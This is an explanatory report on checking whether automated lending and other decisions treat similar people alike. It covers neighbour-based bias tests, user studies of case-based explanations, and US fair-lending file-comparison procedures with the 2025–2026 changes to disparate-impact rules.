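| 15 | 55 | 44 |
| 30 | 65 | 57 |
| 50 | 84 | 65 |
| 100 | 107 | 85 |
| 250 | 204 | 148 |

This bank gives the same answer to applicants with the same finances, so any gap in refusal rates must come from financial differences between the two groups of neighbours. In the cases flagged with 15 neighbours, the women near the applicant had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which the bank's formula combines into $224,837, just below the threshold. The men averaged $96,182 and $26,347, which comes to $227,919, just above it.

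The flags therefore reflect imperfect matching around the threshold, the same problem that makes a single pair weak evidence. Statistical significance doesn't solve it, because the gap in finances is real and not an accident of sampling. With 250 neighbours, the search has to go farther from each woman, and the number of flags nearly quadruples. (Whether the women's lower salaries are themselves a reason for concern is a separate question, which Alvarez and Ruggieri address with a counterfactual version of the test.)

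A checker can set a maximum distance and report when too few comparable people fall within it. It also helps to compare the two groups' average attributes before comparing their refusal rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that 30 is a common group size in situation testing outside computing, but no single number suits every dataset. A finding that holds for 15, 30 and 50 close neighbours is more convincing than one that appears only at 250.

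### Checking the neighbourhood before trusting it

Situation testing takes equal numbers of people from both groups, however far away they are. Ayoobi and colleagues instead start with the nearest people, regardless of group, then check whether this neighbourhood can support a conclusion.

They first calculate each group's local success rate, which is the share of its members in the neighbourhood who received the favourable decision. If 5 of the 10 women and 9 of the 12 men near Ana got loans, the rates are 0.50 and 0.75, and the women's disadvantage is 0.25. Three possible objections can weaken this conclusion:

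- **Size.** A few people may be exceptions. The objection gets weaker as the neighbourhood grows and disappears at a minimum that the checker sets, such as 30 people.
- **Objectivity.** Someone may have picked the people to suit an argument. If the neighbourhood contains two people, it must also contain everyone in the data whose record lies between theirs. Taking everyone within a fixed distance of Ana always meets this condition.
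- **Diversity.** The neighbourhood may contain too few people from one group. Ayoobi and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is 1 when each group makes up half the neighbourhood and 0 when one group is absent. With one woman in every ten people, it is 0.47. The checker can accept a value below 1, since a minority group will rarely make up half of any neighbourhood.

Each objection has a strength between 0 and 1. Under one of the rules Ayoobi and colleagues consider, the strength of the conclusion that women are at a disadvantage is

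$$\max\{0,\ (1-r_1)(1-s)(1-o)(1-v) - (1-r_2)\}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the success rates of women and men, and $s$, $o$ and $v$ are the objections about size, objectivity and diversity. If all three objections are zero, the result is simply $r_2-r_1$. Ana's neighbourhood has 22 people, eight short of a minimum of 30, so $s$ is 8/30. If it passes the other two checks, the strength of the conclusion falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

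Ayoobi and colleagues then combine neighbourhoods of 50, 100 and 200 people. They start by assuming there is no bias, then count a neighbourhood where the protected group does worse as evidence for bias and one where it does better as evidence against it. Combining the neighbourhoods makes the result less dependent on one choice of size. But the nearest 50 people are also among the nearest 100 and 200, so agreement between the three neighbourhoods is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate samples.

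### Tests with a known answer

To test the method, Ayoobi and colleagues planted biases in classifiers for US census data. One classifier predicted a low income for every woman, and another for every Black woman. A third changed the prediction to a low income for some women, depending on their neighbourhoods. The table compares the share of planted cases found by the new method and by Waller and colleagues' earlier method, which searches for the attribute value that distinguishes a person.

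| Who received the biased prediction | Neighbours | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every woman | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Every woman | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Every Black woman | 50 | 96% | 0% |
| Every Black woman | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Some women | 50 | 100% | 44% |
| Some women | 200 | 100% | 22% |

The perfect result for the third classifier is less impressive because Ayoobi and colleagues defined the planted bias in much the same way as their method detects it. They changed the prediction for a woman when women in her neighbourhood already had a lower success rate under the original classifier.

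The result for Black women is more informative, because Ayoobi and colleagues planted that bias without using neighbourhoods. However, anyone using the new method has to name the group to test, a limitation it shares with situation testing. Alvarez and Ruggieri found that testing for discrimination by sex and by race separately doesn't capture discrimination against people who are, for example, both female and non-white. They recommend testing the combination as a group of its own.

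### Counts without a known answer

Ayoobi and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical classifier on the COMPAS data about US defendants and tested 1,000 people. Their method flagged bias against African-American people in 77 cases, compared with 2 for the earlier method. It flagged fewer cases for Hispanic people, 13 compared with 26. Each method flagged one white person. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, made the predictions instead, their method flagged 129 cases for African-American people and the earlier method flagged none.

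Nobody knows how many of these 1,000 people the classifier treated unfairly, so the counts of 77 and 2 don't show which method is more accurate. The additional flags could be cases that the earlier method missed or false alarms. Both methods would also give different results with other neighbourhood sizes.

The same method found 77 African-American people and only one white person, which is stronger evidence that something differs between the groups. Ayoobi and colleagues note that this contrast fits earlier research on COMPAS. But the counts also depend on how many people from each group were in the sample. A neighbourhood of 200 may also contain African-American defendants with more previous offences than the white defendants near them, and the flags in the invented bank example arose in the same way.

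These counts are most useful for deciding which files to read first. To get some idea of how far to trust them, a checker could also plant a known bias in the same classifier and measure how much of it each method detects.

### When the decision depends on the model or the run

A classifier can treat all similar people alike even though some of its decisions depend on an arbitrary choice of which classifier to use. Several classifiers may be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If two classifiers are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, they can disagree about as many as 200, because each may be wrong about a different 100.

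Suppose the lender had considered a second formula that subtracts twice the debt and accepts scores of at least 20, and that both formulas predicted past repayments equally well.

| Applicant | Original score (30 needed) | Alternative score (20 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28, refused | 18, refused |
| Ben | 30, accepted | 20, accepted |
| Cem | 26, refused | 14, refused |
| Dana | 28, refused | 20, accepted |
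| Eli | 33, accepted | 24, accepted |
| Fay | 32, accepted | 18, refused |

Either formula would treat identical records identically. Ana's refusal doesn't depend on which formula the lender picked, but Dana's refusal and Fay's loan do. Comparing neighbours under the original formula alone wouldn't reveal this, so the checker has to obtain or train several classifiers of similar accuracy and record how many accept each person. The lender could then send cases where the classifiers' decisions differ to a member of staff.

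A language model's output can also vary from one run to the next, because its words are often sampled partly at random. Suppose a model accepts Ana's record in 70% of runs. If another applicant had an identical record and the lender ran the model once on each, the two applicants would get different decisions 42% of the time. Dwork's condition would still hold, as with the random thresholds discussed earlier.

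A checker should therefore run each record many times before attributing a difference in the decisions to a difference in the records. Twenty runs would estimate Ana's 70% chance with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and 100 runs would reduce that to about 5. The runs should also vary the wording of the request, since some of one model's decisions changed with the wording in the 2025 experiments by Mayne and colleagues.

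## How well people judge consistency from the cases they are shown

A consistency check usually ends with a person interpreting a comparison. Researchers have run many experiments on how people interpret such comparisons, but these experiments measure different things.

If a reviewer reads Cem's file and feels that Ana's refusal was fair, that feeling is perceived fairness. It could be just as strong if the lender had approved Gus, whose record is weaker than Ana's on every attribute. To measure detection, a researcher has to include known inconsistencies like Gus's loan, then count how many of them reviewers find and how often they object to consistent decisions. To measure whether people decide better, the researcher has to check whether reviewers reverse the wrong refusals and uphold the right ones.

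Most of the experiments below measured perceived fairness or something close to it.

### How fair a decision feels

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), ran three studies with invented decisions, all of which went against the person concerned. In one example, a car insurer refuses to give Sarah its cheapest premium. Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years, covers 800 miles a month and does 20% of that driving at night. Participants read one of four explanations, or none:

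| Style | What participants read about Sarah's premium |
|---|---|
| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, had an accident in the following year |
| Sensitivity-based | Sarah would have qualified with 10% or less night driving, or with 700 miles a month or less |
| Influence-based | Plus and minus signs showing how much each factor affected the predicted chance of an accident |
| Demographic-based | The share of drivers in each of Sarah's categories who qualified, such as 31% of those in their thirties |

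The sensitivity-based explanation lists counterfactual explanations. The case-based one begins "This decision was based on thousands of similar cases from the past" and then describes Claire, who is 38, has driven for 18 years and drives 850 miles a month, 25% of them at night.

Claire's record can't show whether the insurer was consistent, because participants learned only about the accident and not which premium Claire paid.

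In the first study, 19 people in a British city talked through 15 decisions each. Some objected to any judgement based on other people. One said that an employee's poor performance after promotion didn't mean a similar colleague would also do badly, since something else might have influenced the result. Another wanted to know how many previous customers the insurer had looked at.

The second study divided 325 online participants into five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 decisions, with one style of explanation throughout, or none. Participants rated on five-point scales whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation made little difference, except to ratings of how fair the loan process was and how appropriate the factors were.

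In the third study, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation. This time, participants rated the process as less fair, the factors as less appropriate and the loan applicants as less deserving of the outcome when explanations were case-based than when they were sensitivity-based.

People may therefore dislike case-based explanations mainly when they have another style to compare them with. An applicant who gets one letter from one lender is in much the same position as a participant in the 325-person study. The explanations also differed in length and format, which Binns and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the ratings. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, without a real classifier, so participants had no actual inconsistency to find.

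Case-based explanations didn't come last in a much larger experiment on hiring, *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (Shulner-Tal and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 3,068 US crowdworkers in the analysis read one recommendation about one job candidate. The recommendation came from an AI system or a human expert, and the candidate was above or below average. Participants saw no explanation, one of the four styles above, or a certification-based explanation, which gave the results of an audit. They then rated fairness from −3 to 3, with no neutral option.

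When no explanation was given, participants rated the AI's recommendations as less fair than the human expert's. They rated the AI's recommendations as fairer with certification-based or sensitivity-based explanations than with demographic-based ones. No other differences between explanation styles were significant, and style accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings.

When the AI's recommendation came with a case-based explanation, its fairness rating no longer differed significantly from that of a human expert who gave no explanation. People still felt they understood the AI's recommendation less well than the expert's. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people considered the two equally fair, and fairness ratings don't measure whether either of them treated candidates consistently.

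Participants gave low fairness ratings when a recommendation plainly clashed with the candidate's qualities, for example when the AI or the expert advised against hiring an above-average candidate. They could see this from that candidate's record alone. Inconsistency is harder to notice because it depends on how other candidates were treated.

### Which explanations exposed racial bias

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used the same four styles with a real classifier that did have a racial bias. They trained it on the COMPAS data to predict whether US defendants would reoffend, using race, age, seriousness of the charge, previous convictions and juvenile convictions.

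One of the defendants, Iliana, is African-American and aged between 18 and 29, with a minor charge, no previous adult convictions and a juvenile record. The classifier predicted that Iliana would reoffend. Dodge and colleagues give this example of the explanations:

| Style | What participants read about Iliana |
|---|---|
| Case-based | The training data contained 10 identical people, 6 of whom reoffended |
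| Sensitivity-based | The prediction would have been different if Iliana had been white, or older than 39 |
| Influence-based | One plus sign for being African-American and four for being 18 to 29, where more plus signs mean a higher risk |
| Demographic-based | 55% of African-American people and 40% of white people had reoffended |

The experiment included two kinds of unfairness, one of which affected the whole model. Half of the 160 US crowdworkers saw predictions from the original classifier, in which being African-American counted towards a prediction of reoffending. The other half saw predictions from a classifier trained on adjusted data, which reduced the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

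The other kind affected a few defendants, including Iliana, for whom changing only the entry for race reversed the original classifier's prediction. Each participant saw only one style of explanation and judged six defendants, two of whom were affected in this way. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

Participants rated the original classifier's predictions as less fair than those of the adjusted classifier. They also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair. Their ratings of these predictions dropped more with case-based and sensitivity-based explanations, which concern one defendant, than with influence-based and demographic-based ones, which describe the whole model or dataset. The evidence for some of these comparisons is weak. The difference between sensitivity-based and influence-based explanations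 was statistically significant, but the one between case-based and influence-based explanations fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Sensitivity-based explanations were best at exposing predictions that depended on race, but only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants considered it fair or were neutral. Reading that a white defendant would have received a better prediction didn't lower their fairness ratings.

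Dodge and colleagues don't name any explanation style as the best at exposing the bias in the whole model, but participants' written comments give some indication of what each style drew attention to. Nearly all the participants who questioned the underlying data had seen case-based or demographic-based explanations. Influence-based explanations prompted more comments about how much weight the classifier gave each attribute.

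The case-based explanations couldn't have shown that the classifier treated Iliana differently because of race. The ten identical people were all African-American too, and the six-out-of-ten figure describes what they did afterwards, not what the classifier predicted for them. To find the inconsistency, a participant would have needed to see white defendants with otherwise identical records and the classifier's predictions for them.

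Ratings may have fallen because the predictions that depended on race were all close to the decision threshold, where the classifier's average confidence was only 52%. People whose records were identical to these defendants' would often have split almost evenly between reoffending and not reoffending. Before the experiment, Dodge and colleagues expected such low percentages to make people doubt a prediction, and some participants did object to them. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant to only 22 people with identical records, just over half of whom had reoffended.

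These participants could have rated a race-dependent prediction poorly only because the evidence looked thin, without suspecting that race played a part. They would presumably have objected just as much to an equally uncertain prediction that didn't depend on race. Such uncertainty was common. In 24% of the test cases, 45% to 55% of the identical people had the predicted outcome.

Case-based explanations also received slightly lower fairness ratings overall than influence-based and demographic-based ones, although these differences weren't quite significant either. If people distrust a whole style of explanation, their low ratings can't show which decisions were unfair.

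### Feeling helped and doing better

In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) measured how helpful people found similar cases and how well they performed after seeing them. They trained a classifier to label houses in Iowa as high or low in value. For a given house, their case-based explanation used a distance measure based on the classifier's weights to find and show the five most similar houses with the same label and the five most similar with the opposite label.

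The 86 participants who passed the attention checks saw forty houses, each with one of four kinds of explanation. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and then predicted how the classifier would label a similar house.

| Explanation | Enough information | More confident | Prediction test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Importance of each attribute | 3.76 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
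| Similar cases | 4.02 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.10 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

Compared with no explanation, both similar cases and importance scores made people feel better informed and more confident. But similar cases didn't significantly improve how people did on the test, and people shown importance scores did significantly worse. Anyone relying on people's own ratings would have concluded that importance scores helped.

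Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too simple to show a benefit from similar cases. It also didn't measure how well people check consistency. Someone could learn to predict exactly what a lender's classifier will do and still not notice that it penalises one postcode for no good reason.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) presents a method that chooses neighbours typical of their class, instead of simply taking the nearest ones. In a user study, people unfamiliar with the subject were better at identifying misclassified cases when they saw these examples. They were also faster, averaging 12.9 seconds per judgement instead of 15.7.

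This improvement barely showed in their opinions. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two methods. When the classifier was wrong, the average helpfulness rating was 3.11 for the typical examples and 3.27 for the nearest ones.

This is evidence that participants could detect wrong predictions. The experiment with butterflies and chest X-rays described earlier also tested whether people could classify correctly, and the choice of examples made a large difference there too. Neither result carries over directly to judging consistency. A lender that showed Ana only typical refused applicants might choose people with far more debt and leave out Cem, and its typical accepted applicants might earn far more than Ben. Examples like these can make the difference between the classes clear while leaving out the close pairs that a consistency check needs.

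### Finding the disadvantaged group on a dashboard

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people could detect biases that the researchers had planted. They built FairAware, a dashboard that reports how fairly a program suggests vacancies to job seekers. Its data described 10,000 invented candidates and contained biases related to age, gender and language fluency. The researchers asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute and name the group that experienced the most bias.

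Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. The remaining 14 answers were wrong, but only four named the wrong group, and most of the rest were too vague to count. So when people clearly named a group, they were nearly always right.

The participants were much worse at explaining what they had seen. Verheyden and colleagues tested their understanding with nine questions, six of them open-ended. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Neither score predicted who would find the right group. People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants tended to be younger.

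The dashboard's design helps explain how people could succeed without much understanding. Its home page showed the three groups with the worst overall fairness scores and used traffic-light colours to mark how serious each result was, so participants could find the answer without knowing how the program had calculated it.

FairAware showed each group's average consistency score, which was one of the four measures behind the overall score. Users could click to see how many people in the group the program had treated inconsistently, but they never saw anyone's record, to protect candidates' privacy. The result of 42 out of 70 therefore shows how well people read group summaries, not how often they would spot Gus's loan in a set of files. The experiment also had no comparison group using a different display, so it can't show how much the dashboard helped.

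People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the dashboard. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood it better (a correlation of 0.51), but familiarity was only weakly correlated with test scores (0.20). The human resources employees scored no better than the job seekers. The dashboard included a diagram of how the attributes were related, meant to help with a later task about the causes of a bias. Seven people called the diagram the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for that task.

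Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools. A useful question for a consistency check might be whether a score of 0.95 means that 5% of people received the wrong decision. A reviewer who wrongly thinks it does could badly misjudge a lender.

### Decisions after seeing evidence of bias

A reviewer who recognises a bias may still not act on it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether people act on a bias they recognise. In an online study, 48 people made simulated parole decisions using explanations derived from definitions of fairness. According to its title, the explanations made the decisions fairer.

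The researchers produced these explanations with a random number generator and sorted them by whether they indicated low or high bias. This let them control exactly how much bias each participant read about, but the experiment therefore tested how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether they can find bias in a set of similar records. For a lender, the closest equivalent would be a written warning to the loan officer that the classifier may have treated Ana unfairly, and someone would still have to check whether it was true.

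A reviewer's experience may matter too. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that explains a risk score to people who screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Twelve data and social scientists with no background in screening reported relying on the score "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of their cases, compared with 16% for 13 experienced screeners. One scientist admitted having no idea what was going on in a case and deferring completely to the model. These self-reports don't show which group made better decisions, but they are a reason for caution about assuming that crowdworkers and professional reviewers will respond to the same evidence in the same way.

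### Why child-welfare screeners rejected similar cases

Before those tests, Zytek and colleagues had also designed a screen showing similar past cases. They worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county, who decide which reports to investigate. A program scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A team usually spends five to ten minutes on a case.

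The screen found similar past cases with a nearest-neighbour search that weighted every factor equally. It showed them in rows along a shared timeline, with markers for earlier reports, investigations and removals from home.

Some screeners had said in interviews that they would like to see similar cases, while others thought this would be too much to take in. When the researchers showed them the design, the screeners worried that it would lead to bad decisions. Their profession discourages basing a decision on past cases that merely seem similar, because this can create bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if earlier teams were quicker to investigate families in one district, they would have found more problems there, and those findings would appear to justify investigating another family there.

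Zytek and colleagues left the screen of similar cases out of both the decision tool and their formal user studies. The objection that similar cases could bias people is therefore a professional judgement that the studies didn't test. County officials suggested using the screen later, away from live decisions, to investigate unusual predictions.

The screeners had a related concern about a "what-if" screen, which let them change facts about a case and see the new score. They feared that people would mistake the changes for recommended actions or real causes. The user study did include this screen, and the experienced screeners called it helpful in only 16% of cases, compared with 92% for a list of the factors behind the score. Like the officials, though, the screeners thought what-if questions could be useful in supervision, when someone reviews a decision a team has already made.

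A loan check has the same two stages. An officer who sees Cem's refusal before deciding on Ana's application may copy it, along with any mistake in it. An auditor who compares the two files a month later can't influence either decision and has time to retrieve the whole pool.

### Laying out a comparison that people can use

Participants in the housing study liked being able to compare similar houses with different values, but some found the tables too full. The child-welfare screeners were already used to listing risk factors and protective factors side by side, so Zytek and colleagues added a view that did the same. They also shortened the list of factors shown at first from more than 400 to ten, after users complained about its length.

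These preferences fit the attribute-by-attribute tables described earlier, except that those tables need a row for every attribute. A reasonable compromise is to put the rows with differences first and keep the complete table available. The checker should decide in advance how to order the rows, so that nobody can hide an inconvenient difference low in the table.

A long list of factors can also confuse people when some of them overlap. The child-welfare program recorded a child's exact age and also had yes-or-no entries for different age ranges. These entries may seem to contradict each other when shown together. In a comparison table, they would also make one difference in age look like several differences, so a checker should combine them into one row.

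Different people may also need different displays. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) offer a way to find out which displays people need before building any. They gave 32 people without technical training printed cards showing twelve ways of presenting an explanation, including similar examples and counterfactual examples. Participants chose, ranked and combined the cards for particular purposes, and could draw new ones. One purpose was to check whether a program that predicts diabetes works equally well for people of different genders, ages and ethnic groups.

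A lender could use the same exercise to design a form for its reviewers. But many of the cards contained made-up placeholder details, and nobody had to use them to find a real bias. The exercise can show what people expect to find useful, but the housing study suggests that this does not always improve their performance.

### Where similar cases help and where they mislead

These experiments give more support to using similar cases in a review after the decision than to showing them to someone who is about to decide. Even for a review, the support is indirect, because the experiments measured fairness ratings, the detection of wrong predictions and the reading of group summaries. None tested how often reviewers find a known inconsistency among individual files.

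A counterfactual explanation that changes only race is easier to interpret than a set of similar cases when the question is just whether a classifier used race directly. It shows the unequal treatment explicitly, although the reader still has to consider it unfair. Similar cases are more useful for checking what a lender did, provided the reader sees the decision each person received and not only what happened to them later.

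Cases chosen to persuade people are the most likely to mislead them. KLEOR, described earlier, picks precedents that people find convincing, and such a precedent could make an inconsistent refusal look as well founded as a correct one. People may also be easier to persuade of what they already believe. The reason the child-welfare screeners gave most often for trusting a risk score was that they agreed with it. So a loan officer who already considers Ana a poor risk may accept Cem's refusal as confirmation and never ask to see Gus's file.

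One precaution is to hide the lender's decisions at first. The reviewer reads the records of Ana, Ben, Cem and Gus, writes down which of them should receive the same decision and which applications are stronger, and only then sees the decisions. This prevents the reviewer from inventing a justification to fit the outcome. It doesn't remove the reviewer's prejudices, so two people should do it separately.

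The lender can also test its reviewers by planting inconsistencies in, say, 10 of 100 comparisons. If a reviewer flags 40 comparisons, including 8 of the planted ones, they have found 80% of the inconsistencies but raised 32 false alarms. A second reviewer might flag only 8 comparisons, 6 of them correctly. They find fewer inconsistencies, but their 2 false alarms create far less unnecessary work. A survey of how confident the reviewers felt wouldn't reveal this difference.

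The planted cases need an answer that reviewers can be expected to agree on. In the Maryland experiment described earlier, participants split almost evenly over whether similar defendants could fairly receive different predictions. A pair like Gus and Ana is a better test because reviewers can judge it without weighing one attribute against another.

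## Comparing approved and refused files in bank supervision, and what applicants are told

US bank examiners have a written procedure for comparing approved and refused loan files. Five federal agencies issued it in 2009, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which publishes the text as *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has adapted it in its *Comptroller's Handbook, Fair Lending* (2023).

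The examiners look for disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids it in every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it in home loans. A difference in treatment that legitimate factors don't explain can be enough to establish it, even without proof of prejudice. Examiners don't try to determine whether the bank made the correct decision about any one applicant.

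### Choosing the files

Examiners first choose what the OCC calls a focal point, for example a bank's car loans over the past 12 months, with women as the protected group and men as the control group. They then sample refused applicants from the protected group and approved applicants from the control group. The number of files available determines how many they read.

| Sample | Files available | Minimum to read | Maximum to read |
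|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, protected group | 5–50 | all | 50 |
| | 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| | over 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Approved, control group | 20–50 | 20 | 50 |
| | 51–250 | 51 | 125 |
| | over 250 | 100 | 300 |

The approved sample also can't be more than five times the size of the refused sample. With 12 refusals and 200 approvals, examiners would read all 12 refused files and between 51 and 60 approved ones.

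With fewer than five refusals or 20 approvals, examiners normally choose another focal point. The OCC allows exceptions, such as a bank that approved almost all of 100 White applicants and refused all four Black applicants. When there are far more files than the table allows for, OCC economists usually build a statistical model instead. Examiners may still read some files to look for data errors or factors missing from the model.

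Lenders generally can't record race or sex for loans other than mortgages, so examiners may have to infer them, for example from a surname or first name. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which tends to hide real differences between them.

From these samples, examiners pick out the marginal files, where the applicant was neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. The FDIC expects discrimination in these files because close cases leave more room for discretion and because the result may depend on how much help the bank gives. For example, a loan officer might suggest a way to reduce a debt or ask about an error in a credit report for one applicant but not for another.

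A marginal refusal may have narrowly missed the requirement that the bank gave as its reason, or it may have had a problem that looked serious but was easy to solve, such as a high debt that the applicant had enough savings to pay off. A marginal approval may have barely met the standard, or met it only because the bank waived a rule.

Examiners record each marginal applicant's attributes in a spreadsheet, with a space for comments on any help the bank gave. They choose the marginal files by judgement and can see the bank's decisions as they choose, so two teams could choose different files and reach different results.

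### A worked comparison

Suppose a bank refuses car loans to applicants whose debt payments exceed 43% of their income. Examiners compare three women the bank refused for this reason with three men it approved. The figures for Hana and Karl come from an example in the procedures.

| Applicant | Decision | Ratio the bank used | Ratio with overtime pay counted for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | refused | 46% | 41% |
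| Ines | refused | 45% | 45% |
| Jana | refused | 50% | 48% |
| Karl | approved | 42% | 42% |
| Leo | approved | 44% | 44% |
| Milo | approved | 38% | 38% |

By the bank's figures, every approved man has a lower ratio than every refused woman. But the bank counted Karl's overtime pay as income and ignored Hana's. Examiners have to adjust for such differences before they compare applicants, and the adjustment lowers Hana's ratio to 41%.

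Examiners then rank the refused applicants by how close they came to meeting the requirement. Hana now ranks first, so she becomes the benchmark. Karl and Leo are no better than Hana on this measure, so examiners mark their loans as overlap approvals. They then compare both men with the other refused women. Ines and Jana have higher ratios than either man, so Hana's is the only refusal in question. The bank has to explain why it counted Karl's overtime but not Hana's, and why it approved Leo above its own limit.

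The precedent test described earlier finds a conflict only if the refused person is at least as strong as the approved person on every attribute. This ranking uses only the attribute behind the refusal, so it will flag more pairs. Leo may have had large savings, for example, in which case it is up to the bank to say so.

Comparing just two files can be enough to identify a potential violation. The OCC tells examiners to treat any clear instance of potential disparate treatment as one, whatever the sample size.

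### Weighing the bank's explanation

OCC examiners put their questions in writing and record every answer, including any that the bank later replaces with a better one. They must not invent a justification for the bank. A missed payment in Hana's file explains the refusal only if the bank relied on it at the time.

The FDIC's *Fair Lending*, an appendix in the August 2025 edition of its examination manual, lists common explanations and describes how to judge them. The OCC has a similar list.

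| The bank's explanation | How examiners judge it |
|---|---|
| The approved person was already a customer | Did existing customers in the protected group get the same advantage? |
| One branch or loan officer was stricter | Was the strict one strict with both groups, and the lenient one lenient with both? |
| It was a close call | Acceptable if the applicants had different strengths and weaknesses, but not if they were identical |
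| The loan officer had a gut feeling | Doubtful, unless the officer can name a specific fact behind it |
| The loan was a favour, for example to a relative of an important customer | May be lawful, but doubtful if an ordinary prudent bank wouldn't value the favour |
| Staff misunderstood a rule | Did the misunderstanding affect both groups? |
| The bank is inconsistent with everyone | Did similar people in the protected group get favourable treatment about as often? |

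The FDIC and the OCC differ on some points. When a bank cites an unusual lending standard, the OCC expects records showing that the bank applied it consistently, while the FDIC accepts the standard without such records if it is prudent. The FDIC also excuses a reasonable misunderstanding by staff when the bank has no examples from both groups.

The last explanation in the table shows how fair-lending law differs from the broader idea of treating like cases alike. A bank that decides similar applications almost at random hasn't discriminated if both groups benefit and suffer equally. The OCC would warn the bank about its poor controls but find no violation. Ana could reasonably complain about Gus's loan even if sex and race played no part, but a fair-lending examiner could not uphold that complaint.

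To check a claim of random inconsistency, examiners need the approvals in the protected group and the refusals in the control group, which they left out of the original samples. Comparing only refused women with approved men will turn up some suspicious pairs at any bank that makes enough careless decisions.

### Credit scores and manual overrides

When a scoring formula alone decides applications, the OCC doesn't consider two applicants similarly situated if they differ on the attributes in the score. This applies only if the bank handled both applications in the same way beforehand and uses the score lawfully. The invented lender could therefore defend its decisions on Ana and Ben by pointing to the formula.

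Unequal treatment can still occur before the program calculates a score. A loan officer might help one applicant document extra income, or classify the same job as permanent for one person and temporary for another. To look for this, OCC examiners compare 50 refused applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the control group who scored just above it. They check whether staff described the applicants' qualifications in the same way and gave both groups the same help.

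It can also occur afterwards, when staff override the result. A low-side override approves someone who scored too low, as in Gus's case. A high-side override refuses someone whose score was high enough. For low-side overrides, examiners do the following:

1. Find the lowest score among the control-group applicants approved by override.
2. List the refused applicants in the protected group who scored at least that much.
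3. Check whether the reasons for any of the overrides also applied to them.
4. Ask the bank to explain any case where they did.

Suppose Gus, in the control group, scored 24 and Ana, in the protected group, scored 28, so Ana is on the list. If staff approved Gus because he had been a customer for a long time, and Ana had been one for just as long, the lender has to explain why it made no exception for her. For high-side overrides, examiners check whether the reasons for refusing people in the protected group also applied to people in the control group who were approved with similar or lower scores.

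Warning signs include frequent overrides, long lists of permitted override reasons without guidance on their importance, and frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as the recorded reason.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Comparing files can't reveal a problem with a rule that the bank applies to everyone. The 2009 procedures give the example of a bank that makes no home loans below $60,000. If minority applicants tend to have lower incomes or live where houses are cheaper, the rule will exclude more of them. Lawyers call this disparate impact. According to the procedures, such a rule could break the law unless the bank had a business need for it and no less harmful rule could meet that need.

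US federal regulators have now largely abandoned this approach. Executive Order 14281 told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, dates the order to 23 April 2025. The OCC stopped looking for disparate impact and removed references to it from its handbook on 14 July 2025.

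The largest change came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, the main regulation under ECOA. Since 1977, Regulation B had said that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test and states that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

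The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on when interpreting other discrimination laws. The old regulation relied instead on the legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers those effects.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to challenge the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second lawsuit over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

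Disparate impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015, and under some state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the change to matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business loans, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

Examiners can still compare files because disparate treatment remains illegal, and these comparisons may become more important. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says lenders' legal risk is moving from statistical outcomes towards how they make and document decisions, which is what a file review examines.

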